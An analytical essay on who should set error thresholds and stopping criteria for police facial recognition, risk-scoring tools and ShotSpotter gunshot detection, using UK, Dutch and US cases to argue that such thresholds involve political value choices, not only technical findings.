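# Who should set safety criteria before a data-driven public-safety decision system goes live

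## What has to be decided before a public-safety decision system goes live?

A public-safety decision system is software that uses data to score, match or rank people, places or events to help officials decide whom or what to act on. Police forces use such systems to find wanted people and plan patrols, cities use them to monitor large crowds, and welfare agencies use them to choose which benefit claims to check. The operator is the public body that uses the system, and the vendor is the company that builds or sells it.

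Before a public-safety decision system goes live, someone has to decide what it may do, how often it may be wrong and what would make the operator switch it off. These conditions are its safety criteria. Much of the argument over police technology in Britain and welfare software in the Netherlands is about who should set them.

### Five kinds of system

Live face matching checks people as they walk past a camera. British Transport Police, which polices Britain's railways, began a pilot in February 2026, and its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure. A senior officer authorises the deployment and picks a watchlist, a set of images of people the police want to find. Staff put up signs. Software turns each passing face into a mathematical representation and scores its similarity to the images on the list. If a score passes a threshold that the operator can adjust,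 the software raises an alert. A trained officer or staff member then compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. A false alert is one about someone the system should not have flagged. A missed case is someone on the list who walks by without an alert.

Retrospective face matching takes an image of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, and returns the most similar faces in a stored collection. In Britain that collection is mainly the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament. Police forces make more than 300,000 such searches a year, according to a 2026 police inspectorate review cited in Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Officers arrested Alvi Choudhury at home in Southampton after software matched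 him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he told the New Statesman he had never visited.

Crime prediction tools focus on either places or people. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022) surveys British examples, some of which may no longer be in use. Patrol-Wise, which University College London developed with West Yorkshire Police, predicts burglaries street by street. Avon and Somerset Police give individual offenders a score from 0 to 100 that combines the likelihood of a new offence with the harm it would do. Durham's police used a tool called HART to sort people they had arrested by risk, and those at medium risk could avoid a charge by completing a four-month programme.

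Crowd monitoring can work without identifying anyone. Rotterdam's *Crowd monitoring* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes a dashboard that maps how busy the city is, using traffic, parking and weather data and phone-app locations that the supplier makes anonymous before the city receives them. Control-room staff used it on King's Day 2023 and at the 2024 and 2025 marathons, for instance to decide where to send enforcement officers. On King's Day the city also linked it to social media to look for trouble that might escalate, but later dropped the link.

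Welfare agencies score claimants or their claims for the risk of error or fraud, and officials investigate the highest scores. A child-protection agency can rank reports about families in the same way. In the best-known cautionary case, the Dutch government wrongly accused 20,000 parents of fraud, which prompted a thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Citizen safety in governmental AI-supported decision-making*.

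### Safe because of the system, or safe from it

According to the Delft thesis, it is unacceptable for a government to falsely accuse its citizens or to let criminals who take public money go unpunished. "Citizen safety" covers both problems, but people often use the phrase to mean only one.

When police forces talk about safety, they usually mean the protection a system provides. The London Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live face matching in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them in connection with violence against women and girls. The count doesn't show how many of those people officers would have found anyway, but the arrests are a real benefit to weigh against the costs.

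Campaigners usually use "safety" to mean protection from the system. The SE Londoner reported that officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false facial recognition alert, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition* (Peterson, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), a study for the American research institute RAND, lists concerns that would remain even if the algorithm were perfect. Police could track people's movements without a legitimate reason, or use the cameras to discourage protest and worship.

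The two meanings conflict most directly in the choice of threshold, because lowering it means the police miss fewer wanted people but stop more innocent ones.

### Four kinds of safety criterion

The simplest criteria permit or ban a use. British Transport Police allow live face matching in places where crime data or intelligence point to a problem, when searching for a particular person they expect to pass, and when protecting threatened events or critical infrastructure. They excluded missing people from the watchlists at the start of the pilot. Peterson and colleagues ask whether police will use face matching for minor crimes. An outsider with access to the watchlist and the deployment record can check compliance with such a rule without any statistics.

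Other criteria specify a loss, an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. One such criterion is "No arrest on the strength of a face match alone." An error rate cannot replace it, because the loss depends on what officials do after the match. HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales, reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match through further enquiries. Roughly a third of officers did not know that a match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence. A more accurate algorithm would make wrongful arrests rarer but would not correct these misunderstandings.

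Whoever sets a tolerable error rate also has to define its denominator. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has told its immigration officers that the false alert rate in live matching should generally be 0.1% or lower, according to Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*. Its guidance counts false alerts per 1,000 "comparisons", whereas the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, counts them per person who passes the camera (*Terminology*, 2022). If a comparison meant one face against one watchlist image, a list of 17,000 images would allow 17 false alerts for every passer-by, which cannot be the intent.

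The limit on false alerts also has to specify which population it covers, because an overall ceiling of 0.1% would not reveal an imbalance between groups. Of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in its 2024–25 reporting year, eight involved Black people. According to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That may be right, but it is also a reason to decide beforehand how large a test must be to establish or rule out an imbalance.

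The last kind of criterion is a condition for pausing or stopping the system. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that Essex Police paused live matching after two bias studies the force had commissioned reached different conclusions, and worked with the vendor to change the software. British Transport Police, by contrast, extended its trial to London Underground stations in August 2026 after getting only one alert, which was false, in the previous six months. According to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments between February and July, at a cost of over £320,000. The force replied that officers had made other arrests during the deployments and that it had started with a deliberately limited watchlist. Both points are fair,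 but a stopping condition written in January, such as a minimum number of correct alerts within six months, would have given the force a definite answer on whether to continue.

### Purchase, configuration, launch

These criteria come up at different times. The choice of algorithm at purchase limits the trade-offs available to later users. With a given algorithm, a lower threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones, and only better software or better images can improve both at once. Sometimes one body buys the system and others use it. The Home Office, for example, has chosen an algorithm from the vendor Idemia for a planned national service, and local forces will have to work within its limits. The contract is also the natural place to secure access for outside testers and the right to suspend use, since a buyer has less leverage after signing.

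Configuration covers the threshold, the watchlist rules and the camera positions for facial recognition, and the weights and cut-offs for a risk score. In Durham, the cut-off between medium and high risk determined who could avoid a charge. Thresholds from different vendors can't be compared, because a score has meaning only within the algorithm that produced it. The Metropolitan Police use 0.64, for example, while Essex used 55 on another company's software.

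A system's configuration can change quickly and with little notice. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, found that the Police National Database's algorithm returned more false matches for some demographic groups than for others. The threshold was then raised, which reduced both false and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month in response to operational feedback from police.

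In live matching, the decisions made before launch have to be made again at every deployment. The Metropolitan Police build each watchlist less than 24 hours ahead and delete it straight afterwards, Computer Weekly reports, so the force decides each time whom the cameras should look for. An authorising officer, usually a superintendent or above, also has to judge whether each deployment is necessary and proportionate. Other systems start operating without a clear launch. Rotterdam has run its crowd monitor since April 2023, but in the Algorithm Register the city has left the risk-management field empty and postponed its data-protection and human-rights assessments until "further development and structural deployment". The city rates the impact on citizens as small. That may well be right for a map of crowd density, but it was not for the 2023 social-media link, which began and ended before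 those assessments.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a camera scans 50,000 faces a day, and 20 of them belong to people on the watchlist. The operator can run the same software at either of two thresholds.

| | Setting A (lower threshold) | Setting B (higher threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people found | 90% | 75% |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
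| Correct alerts a day | 18 | 15 |
| Missed cases a day | 2 | 5 |
| False alerts a day | about 50 | about 5 |
| Share of alerts that are false | about 74% | about 25% |

Setting A uses the same two rates that the College of Policing uses to illustrate the terms. It triggers no alert for 99.9% of innocent passers-by, yet nearly three out of four of its alerts point to the wrong person. A wanted person is 900 times as likely as anyone else to set off an alert (90% against 0.1%), but there are about 2,500 other people for each wanted one, so false alerts outnumber correct ones. If 200 wanted people passed each day, the same software at the same threshold would give 180 correct alerts and still about 50 false ones. If only two passed, it would give about two correct alerts and 50 false ones.

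Results this poor have occurred in practice. Daragh Murray, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, examined six early Metropolitan Police trials and told the New Statesman that only eight of 42 matches were correct. The force's current results are far better than either invented setting. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists an estimated 55,970 faces, a watchlist of 17,905 and 14 alerts, none of them false, for Tottenham Court Road on 23 April. A false-alert ceiling of 0.1% would have allowed about 56 false alerts that day, so it barely constrains this operator.

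Even when false alerts are this rare, it matters how few of the people scanned are being sought. The Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, and reported one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The railway trial scanned about as many faces and also had one false alert, so the two had similar rates of false alerts per face. But the Croydon deployments of January and February 2026 brought between 9 and 23 alerts each, nearly all correct, while the railway trial's only alert was false. A trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised fewer than 300 alerts. In *Can police facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?*, Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, says he thinks we can learn more about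 the watchlists than about the technology from that low count. A deployment can therefore meet a criterion for false alerts per face and fail one for the share of alerts that are false.

Missed cases are harder to measure than false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's record includes correct and false alerts, arrests and faces, but not people on the watchlist who walked past undetected, because nobody knows they were there. To measure missed cases, a force has to put its own officers on a test watchlist, which the College of Policing calls a Blue Watchlist, and send them through the crowd. Any operator can bring false alerts close to zero by setting a high enough threshold, but without such a test the public cannot tell how many wanted people the system then misses.

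In the invented example, moving from Setting B to Setting A finds three more wanted people a day and adds about 45 false alerts. That is 15 more false alerts for each missed case avoided, a figure known as the error-cost ratio. Officers would also have to handle 68 alerts a day instead of 20, with less time for each. A detective pursuing a violent suspect might accept that trade-off, while a commuter whom police have already stopped twice by mistake might reject it, and neither would be making an arithmetic error. The vendor could make the choice through a default setting, the officer in charge could make it on the morning the system is used, or a legislature could make it for the whole country.

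### Who sets, who tests, who approves

Deciding whether a public-safety decision system can go live involves three jobs, which different people can do. The first is to set the criterion, for example that the system may wrongly flag no more than 1 person in 10,000. The second is to test whether a particular system meets that criterion in conditions like those of its intended use. The third is to approve the launch, based on the criterion and the test results. A laboratory can do the testing without any view on whether 1 in 10,000 is the right number, and an officer can approve a deployment against a standard that somebody else wrote.

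In practice these jobs overlap. For retrospective matching, testing is separate. The National Physical Laboratory carried out the study behind the government's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, and the Home Office then asked the inspectorate to look at how police use the technology. For live matching, the same laboratory recommended a threshold of 0.64, which the Home Office adopted. That recommendation went beyond testing, which would only report how many errors the software makes at 0.64, and partway to setting the criterion, because it involved a judgment about how many errors are acceptable. South Wales Police let an applicant lower the threshold "with a full rationale", so whoever approves the deployment can also change the standard.

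Britain has no statute specific to police face matching, though the government plans one, and for now a single force can do most of the three jobs itself. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, says police forces in England and Wales are "marking their own homework" when they make claims about accuracy. The Essex pause is some evidence to the contrary, since the force had independent researchers do the testing and acted on a mixed result, for which William Webster, the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, praised it. But nothing obliged Essex to commission the studies or to stop when they disagreed.

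Gikay (2026), responding to the government's consultation on the planned law, proposes to divide these responsibilities differently. An independent body would set and enforce the standards, and for certain deployments the police would need authorisation from outside the force as well as from their own senior officer. A superintendent would still approve most deployments, but the force could not lower the threshold they had to meet.

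## Is a safety criterion a technical finding or a political choice?

In the invented example, Setting A is better than Setting B only for someone who thinks missing one wanted person is worse than wrongly flagging about 15 innocent people. A laboratory can establish the figure of 15 but not whether missing a wanted person is that bad. A limit on errors is therefore partly a political choice, even when a laboratory has checked every figure in it.

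### How many false alerts is one missed case worth?

Let m stand for the harm of one missed case and f for the harm of one false alert, in any unit. Setting A avoids three missed cases, which saves 3m, and adds 45 false alerts, which costs 45f. The move is worth making if 3m is greater than 45f, in other words if m is more than 15 times f. For any two settings of any system, the figure to work out is:

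error-cost ratio = extra false alerts ÷ extra cases found

A lower threshold is an improvement if one missed case is worse than that number of false alerts, and a mistake if it isn't.

The ratio depends on the crowd as well as the software. In the table below, the two settings and the 50,000 faces stay the same, and only the number of wanted people who walk past changes.

| Wanted people passing in a day | Extra people found at Setting A | Extra false alerts | Error-cost ratio |
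|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | about 45 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3 | about 45 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.3 | about 45 | 150 |

An operator who uses Setting A everywhere accepts 1.5 false alerts per extra person found in one place and 150 in another. A national rule about the threshold would not prevent this. PoliticsHome's *Home Office keep no record police use live facial recognition* reports a Home Office source as saying that the department keeps no record of the settings because police forces publish them on their websites.

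Operators can also change the ratio through the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers one vendor's live-matching software at a threshold of 55. With 18,000 images on the list, the software recognised 89% of the listed people who walked past and wrongly flagged about 1 in 5,700 of everyone else. With 1,800 images, the laboratory estimates, it would still recognise 89% but wrongly flag only 1 in 57,000. A force that kept only the most dangerous tenth of its list would therefore avoid nine in ten false alerts, but it would no longer detect the people it removed, and someone would have to judge who was dangerous enough to stay on.

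The formula simplifies by treating all missed cases as equally bad, and all false alerts as equally bad. A false alert that an officer dismisses after a glance at two photographs barely affects the passer-by, while Shaun Thompson's delayed him for half an hour and led to a threat of arrest. The formula also assumes that finding someone prevents the harm. Wheeler's *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools* gives a policing example in which a missed case must be about 32 times as bad as a false alert to justify checking the 1,000 highest scores. Wheeler adds that the analyst has to guess how well the police can intervene, since a police visit will never prevent as much violence as imprisonment. If finding a wanted person prevents the harm only half the time, the 15 in the invented example becomes 30.

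### Measuring errors and judging them

Calling a system safe enough combines a measurement with a judgement. A second laboratory could repeat the test to check the measurement that the software wrongly flags 1 passer-by in 5,700, but this would not confirm or refute the judgement that the rate is acceptable.

Measurement also requires judgement. Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Evidence is never complete, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and a sensible answer depends on the consequences of a mistake. For example, most people would want stronger evidence that a drug is harmless than that a paint does not fade.

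The National Physical Laboratory used video of 401 recruited participants walking past police cameras to test whether the live-matching software treats ethnic groups and sexes equally. At threshold 55, with an enlarged list of 180,000 images, three participants (an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman) set off false alerts. Three cases are too few to establish a difference between groups at the conventional 5% significance level, and the laboratory classed the software as equitable at that setting. At threshold 50 the difference was significant, and the false alert rate for the worst-affected group exceeded the College of Policing's suggested ceiling of 1 in 1,000, so the laboratory classed the software as not equitable.

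The laboratory could instead presume that an important difference between groups exists and ask the vendor to show otherwise. That would protect minorities better, but it would need a much larger test and might delay fair software. Statistics alone do not determine who should get the benefit of the doubt. The laboratory published its criteria and its reasons for them, which is as much as one can expect of a testing body.

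The police disagreed over the Police National Database's threshold even though they had the measurements. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives an idea of what was at stake. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches in the test and identified 91.9% of the people it should have. At 0.8, when the person in the photograph was not in the database, it wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

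While the higher threshold was briefly in force, the share of real searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, according to internal documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The police chiefs' documents acknowledge that the change significantly reduced both bias and operational effectiveness, so the argument was not about whether these effects occurred. Better data would have helped, because the percentages do not show how many of the lost leads were correct. But even with a complete count, the chiefs would still have had to decide how many innocent people they were willing to put in front of investigators for each good lead.

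Researchers could try to find the missing value by surveying the public, studying court awards for wrongful detention, or working out what past thresholds implied. These methods would provide evidence about what certain people think or once accepted, but someone would still have to decide whose opinions count, whether to give extra weight to the people police stop most often, and whether past officials were right.

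Setting a camera's threshold is a political choice because a public body imposes the same trade-off on everyone who passes. A patient who weighs a drug's side effects against its benefits also makes a value judgement, but like many such judgements it is not political, because nobody else need be involved. The people a camera stops by mistake are mostly not the people an arrest would protect, and none of them can choose a different setting, so the public body needs to justify its choice publicly.

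### When "safe" has no sharp boundary

The argument so far has assumed that missed cases and false alerts can at least be measured on the same scale. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) question that assumption in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They start from vagueness, which philosophers illustrate with a heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, it is hard to say which grain's removal turns the heap into something else. "Safe" is vague in the same way. If 1 false alert in 1,000 is tolerable, it is hard to see why 1 in 999 is not.

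The paper sorts responses to vagueness into three positions. Epistemicists think a sharp boundary exists but we don't know where it is, so they would collect more information, for example by inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Ontic incomparabilists think no amount of information would reveal a boundary, because the values involved have no common measure. People who take this view of a technology often reject it outright, as some campaigners do with face recognition. Semantic indeterminists think the boundary lies wherever a community agrees to put it, so two communities can draw it in different places without either being wrong.

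A designer faces normative uncertainty when a right answer exists but they haven't learned it yet, and normative indeterminacy when the people concerned have no agreed standard. Dobbe and colleagues think that safety often involves indeterminacy. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of options that are "on a par", meaning that neither is better, they aren't equal, and the choice between them matters a great deal. Chang was writing about choices made by a single person. Dobbe and colleagues argue that when a choice affects many people with different interests and unequal power, it becomes political, and those affected need a way to object before and after the designers commit themselves.

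In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) illustrate this with a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation. The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a collection of arrest photographs. It reported false matches, 40% of them people of colour, and concluded that the software was unsafe for policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommends for such a serious use. Both could be right about the numbers. The ACLU was asking what would happen to the public if police used the product carelessly, while Amazon was asking whether it worked as specified.

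I would not go all the way with the incomparabilist, though the position is a serious one.

An operator has to pick a threshold even if missed cases and false alerts have no common measure. Anyone who picks Setting A over Setting B is treating one missed case as at least as bad as 15 false alerts. If there is no common measure, the operator creates that ratio by choosing, and so owes people an explanation of the choice.

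### Officials who named a number

Most operators never state how bad they think a missed case is, but Philadelphia's probation department did. In 2005 it asked researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which people under its supervision would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes how the researchers pressed officials to weigh the two kinds of error numerically. The officials considered a missed murderer very serious. A false alert did not trouble them much, since it mainly meant closer supervision and more services for someone who might need them anyway. They settled on a ratio of 10 to 1, treating one missed case as being as bad as ten false alerts.

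That number had a large effect. Only about 1 in 100 of the people in the data faced such a charge. A standard statistical method that gave missed cases no extra weight flagged two people out of 30,000 and missed 321 of the 322 future suspects. The researchers then adjusted a different method, which combines the votes of many decision trees, until it made roughly ten false alerts for each missed case. It found 137 of the 322, missed 185 and wrongly flagged 1,764.

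But these figures don't match what the officials said. If one missed murderer is as bad as ten false alerts, the forecasts do 3,614 units of harm (1,764 false alerts plus ten times 185 missed murderers), while flagging nobody would do 3,220. The discrepancy arises because the researchers matched the 10 to the ratio of total errors, 1,764 to 185, which is about 9.5. Compared with flagging nobody, the forecasts find 137 murderers and add 1,764 false alerts, so they do less harm only if a missed murderer is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alert. The officials would probably have accepted 13, given how little a false alert worried them, but a department can still state a number openly and get a system that implies a different one.

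A later project extended the forecasts to other serious crimes, such as robbery and sexual offences, and applied them to everyone starting probation. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) reports that the department's leaders again began with a ratio of 10 to 1. The resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than officers could supervise. The leaders had calculated that they could handle about 15% of cases at that level, and after several attempts they settled on a model with 11,700 false alerts and 4,468 missed cases, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. Barnes and Hyatt present this ratio as the leaders' view of how much worse a missed case is than a false alert, but it also reflects how many probation officers the city employed. The leaders had not found new evidence that missing a violent offender was less harmful than they had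 first thought.

Durham's HART tool came from the same tradition, and Barnes helped to build it. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, writes that "the organisation", meaning the police force, decided the cost ratios. Urwin, who became the force's head of criminal justice, tested the tool on 14,882 arrests from 2013, with Barnes as thesis supervisor. The force most wanted to avoid rating someone low-risk who then committed a serious offence. This happened 108 times, while in 332 cases someone rated high-risk was not arrested again within two years.

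The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* describes the tool as 98% accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error, which is true of people rated low-risk. Of those people, 108 were later arrested for a serious offence. But Urwin's figures imply that about 726 people rated medium-risk were too, and that rating made someone eligible to avoid a charge. Counting only the low-risk cases as the most dangerous error was a choice. The tool rated only 53% of future serious offenders as high-risk, down from 73% in the data used to build it, so the balance of errors that the force had chosen did not hold on new cases.

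*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes, 2018) includes a checklist for police forces, with questions about whether a force can justify its percentages of false positives and negatives, and whether the consequences of a wrong forecast are an acceptable risk. These are the right questions, and it is sensible to leave the force to answer them, but a force accountable only to itself can choose whatever answers suit its workload.

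The stakes are higher when a score helps to decide whether someone stays in jail. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 7*, part of a set of requirements for risk assessment tools in American criminal justice, identifies two policy decisions that such tools can hide: when the risk to society outweighs the harm of detention to defendants and their families, and how certain a prediction must be before a court relies on it to take away someone's liberty. The second is a case of inductive risk. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, concludes that toolmakers should not make these decisions alone and that policymakers, judicial leaders and the public must be involved. For example, it says a state that wants to reduce mass incarceration should set the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk so that fewer people fall into the higher categories. This advice assumes that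 the cut-offs depend on a policy goal, which a statistician has no special authority to choose.

### The case for leaving it to experts

An analyst might accept all this and still want to keep politicians from setting the threshold. The analyst could argue that people who study crime estimate harms better than the public, whose opinions about risk are inconsistent and follow the news. Economists routinely put prices on crime, lost time and distress, and with those prices the formula gives the right threshold. On this view, a legislature that overrides the result will cause more harm in total, however democratic its procedure.

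Good evidence supports parts of this argument. In a later comparison in Durham, HART's low-risk forecasts were right 78.8% of the time and custody officers' only 66.5%, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, although overall accuracy was almost the same (53.8% against 52.2%). Politics can also distort how officials weigh errors, because a killing by a released prisoner makes the news and a needless refusal of parole does not. Berk and colleagues point out that American judges and parole boards have been extremely sensitive to crimes by people on release since the case of Willie Horton, a convicted felon, became an issue in the 1988 presidential election.

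The complaint about inconsistency applies to experts too. Philadelphia's officials lowered their figure from 10 to 2.6 once they saw the caseload, and Britain's police chiefs reversed their threshold within weeks. People often revise a stated preference when they learn what it entails. That is a reason to show whoever is choosing the consequences before they commit to a number.

Cost-benefit analysis produces a number, but people can still disagree about the prices used to calculate it. Suppose analysts value the harm prevented by finding a wanted person at £3,000 and the harm of a false alert at £100. One missed case is then worth 30 false alerts, and Setting A is better. If they value a false alert at £300, because some of the people stopped miss work or have been wrongly stopped before, one missed case is worth ten and Setting B is better. The £3,000 might come from decent crime statistics,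 but there is no comparable source for the price of a false alert. Asking people what they would pay to avoid a wrongful stop gives the rich more say, because they can afford to pay more. Honest analysts would report the result for both prices and leave the choice between them to someone with the authority to make it.

Which tool performs better can depend on how missed cases are weighed against false alerts. In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, Grogger, Ivandic and Kirchmaier found that a machine-learning model did better than the conventional assessment, using the same questionnaire, on the assumption that missed cases are worse than false alerts. The ranking depends on that assumption, which is a value judgment, though one most people would accept for domestic abuse.

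Analysis can settle the choice when one option makes fewer errors of both kinds, or when every value that anyone defends leads to the same decision. In the murder forecasts, ratios between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1 gave similar enough results that officials had no misgivings. In the face-matching example, someone who thinks a missed case is as bad as 20 false alerts and someone who thinks it is as bad as 200 can both support Setting A. They would disagree about the setting only if their values fell on opposite sides of 15. Analysts can also point out inconsistencies, such as an operator accepting 150 false alerts per extra person found at a quiet station but refusing 15 at a busy one. A legislature that set thresholds without such analysis would be guessing.

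### Why aviation can look purely technical

In aviation and nuclear power, safety criteria often seem to come straight from engineers, mainly because people agree on what must not happen. Passengers, pilots, airlines and manufacturers all lose if an aircraft crashes, and no one is made safer by someone else's crash. Most of the remaining work is therefore finding out what causes crashes and preventing them. Even false alarms cause less conflict in these fields, because a needless cockpit warning inconveniences the same people a genuine one would save.

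Dobbe and colleagues make a similar comparison with a suspension bridge, for which engineers work to an agreed maximum strain. Someone once had to decide how large a safety margin was worth paying for, but the decision is now so familiar that it looks like a fact about bridges. Dobbe (2025) writes in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that broadly supported safety norms for new technologies have often taken decades to establish. Where people don't agree, the question becomes political again, as when people who agree that a reactor must not melt down still disagree about whether to build one near their town.

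Public-safety decision systems mostly lack that agreement, because false alerts and missed threats harm different people. Some criteria come close to the aviation model. Hardly anyone would defend arresting a person on a face match alone, and once people agree on a loss to prevent, engineers can work backwards to the rules that prevent it, as they do with the system-safety method STPA. Requiring further evidence before every arrest would make false alerts less harmful, so some people might accept more of them, but people would still have to decide how many to accept.

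## Should vendors, analysts and standards bodies set the criteria?

Where no law says who decides how many errors a public-safety decision system may make, whoever writes the contract or the code decides. These people usually know far more about the system than a city councillor does, and they are well suited to parts of the job. But they have no special insight into how many errors the public should tolerate, and vendors also have a financial interest in selling the system.

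### A guarantee from the sales department

ShotSpotter is a gunshot detector that many American cities rent. Microphones pick up loud noises, software works out where the likely gunshots came from, and a company employee listens to each recording and decides within about a minute whether to alert the police.

In 2017 ShotSpotter guaranteed the San Francisco police 80% accuracy. Paul Greene, one of its forensic analysts, testified in an attempted-murder trial that the guarantee came from the sales and marketing department, not the engineers, and that the company had to give customers a number, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a 'marketing' ploy* (2017). Its chief executive, Ralph Clark, told the newspaper that the 80% was basically a "subscription warranty" and that customers usually got much better results. Another executive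 later replied, in the ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client*, that sales staff properly have a say in contract guarantees, while the company calculates its actual accuracy from recorded detections.

That is a fair defence of a warranty. A company that promises refunds will promise less than it expects to deliver, and its sales staff know what customers want to hear. But a warranty only sets out when the customer gets money back. A city also needs a safety criterion for when the police should stop relying on the system, and if it has none of its own, it can easily end up using the warranty instead.

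New York came close to doing so. When its police department renewed the ShotSpotter contract in 2021, the two sides agreed that the system must detect 90% of ordinary outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers and place it within 25 metres. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which the city's chief financial officer published in June 2024, gives the formula for checking this:

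performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings not detected + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun, so false alerts raise the score. In Manhattan in July 2022 the company sent 95 alerts, failed to detect 7 shootings and wrongly dismissed 11, so it scored 95 ÷ 113, or 84%. If it had sent another 67 alerts about fireworks and backfiring cars, it would have reached 90% and met the target.

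The formula also compares 18 confirmed shootings that the system missed with 95 alerts, most of which police had not confirmed as shootings. Across the city that month, police confirmed only 20% of alerts. If Manhattan was typical, they confirmed about 19 of its alerts, so the system caught 19 of 37 confirmed shootings, or roughly half.

In the first half of 2023, the contract score rose above 90% in all five boroughs, while the share of alerts that police confirmed fell to between 8% and 13%. This is what one would expect if the formula rewarded extra alerts, but the company had also moved and replaced sensors, and the audit doesn't establish the cause.

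### When is an alert false?

Part of the dispute over ShotSpotter is about what counts as a correct alert. In June 2023 New York's police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings and found that 47 were something else, such as firecrackers. For the other 771 they found no evidence either way. ShotSpotter was right 95% of the time if only the 47 count as errors, but 13% if only the 122 count as successes.

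ShotSpotter (2021) advertised 97% accuracy for 2019 and 2020, based on police departments' reports. An officer who searches a dark street and finds nothing can't tell whether the sound was a firework or a shot whose casings someone picked up, so the company probably never learns of many errors. The police department rejects confirmed shootings as a measure, partly because evidence can turn up after the first search. The company, now called SoundThinking (2024), replied that the audit "measures the wrong thing".

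They are right that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false. But four in five alerts were unresolved, so whoever decided how to count them largely decided the score, and the contract counted them in the vendor's favor. The department could have tracked what happened to these alerts later or investigated a sample more closely, but it did neither.

Even the less favorable figure doesn't show that the city should cancel. There were nearly seven other alerts for each confirmed shooting. That would be the error-cost ratio if all of those alerts were false and nobody would otherwise have reported the shootings, but neither assumption is quite right. Officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they couldn't confirm. They also reached alerts 1 minute 38 seconds sooner than outdoor shootings reported by phone. That is far less than the five minutes claimed in published figures, but it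 could matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding. Somebody has to decide whether the faster response is worth the hours and the extra police stops.

Under its New York City contract, ShotSpotter owed the city a credit worth two weeks' fees for a borough if it missed its target there for two months of a quarter. The credit didn't depend on how many false alerts it sent. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller, complained that this left the company no incentive to reduce them. His office had no power to reject a contract for a badly chosen target, so it returned the renewal on procedural grounds.

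Critics can also adopt a vendor's criteria. In *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, Blake (2026) judges the system in Detroit by three benefits advertised on the company's website: responding to more gunfire, arriving faster and finding more evidence. Blake concludes that it fails on all three. This is a reasonable test of the advertising, but it doesn't cover false alerts, so a system could pass even if it sent officers to hundreds of false alerts caused by fireworks.

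### What a buyer gets with the product

A vendor can also decline to guarantee that its system is accurate or reliable. The Perpetual Lineup (2016), a study of police face recognition from Georgetown University's law school, examined a system that FaceFirst supplied to the San Diego Association of Governments, a regional body that shared it with local police agencies. The study's *Accuracy* section reports that FaceFirst advertised an identification rate above 95% on its website, but in its San Diego contract made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the product.

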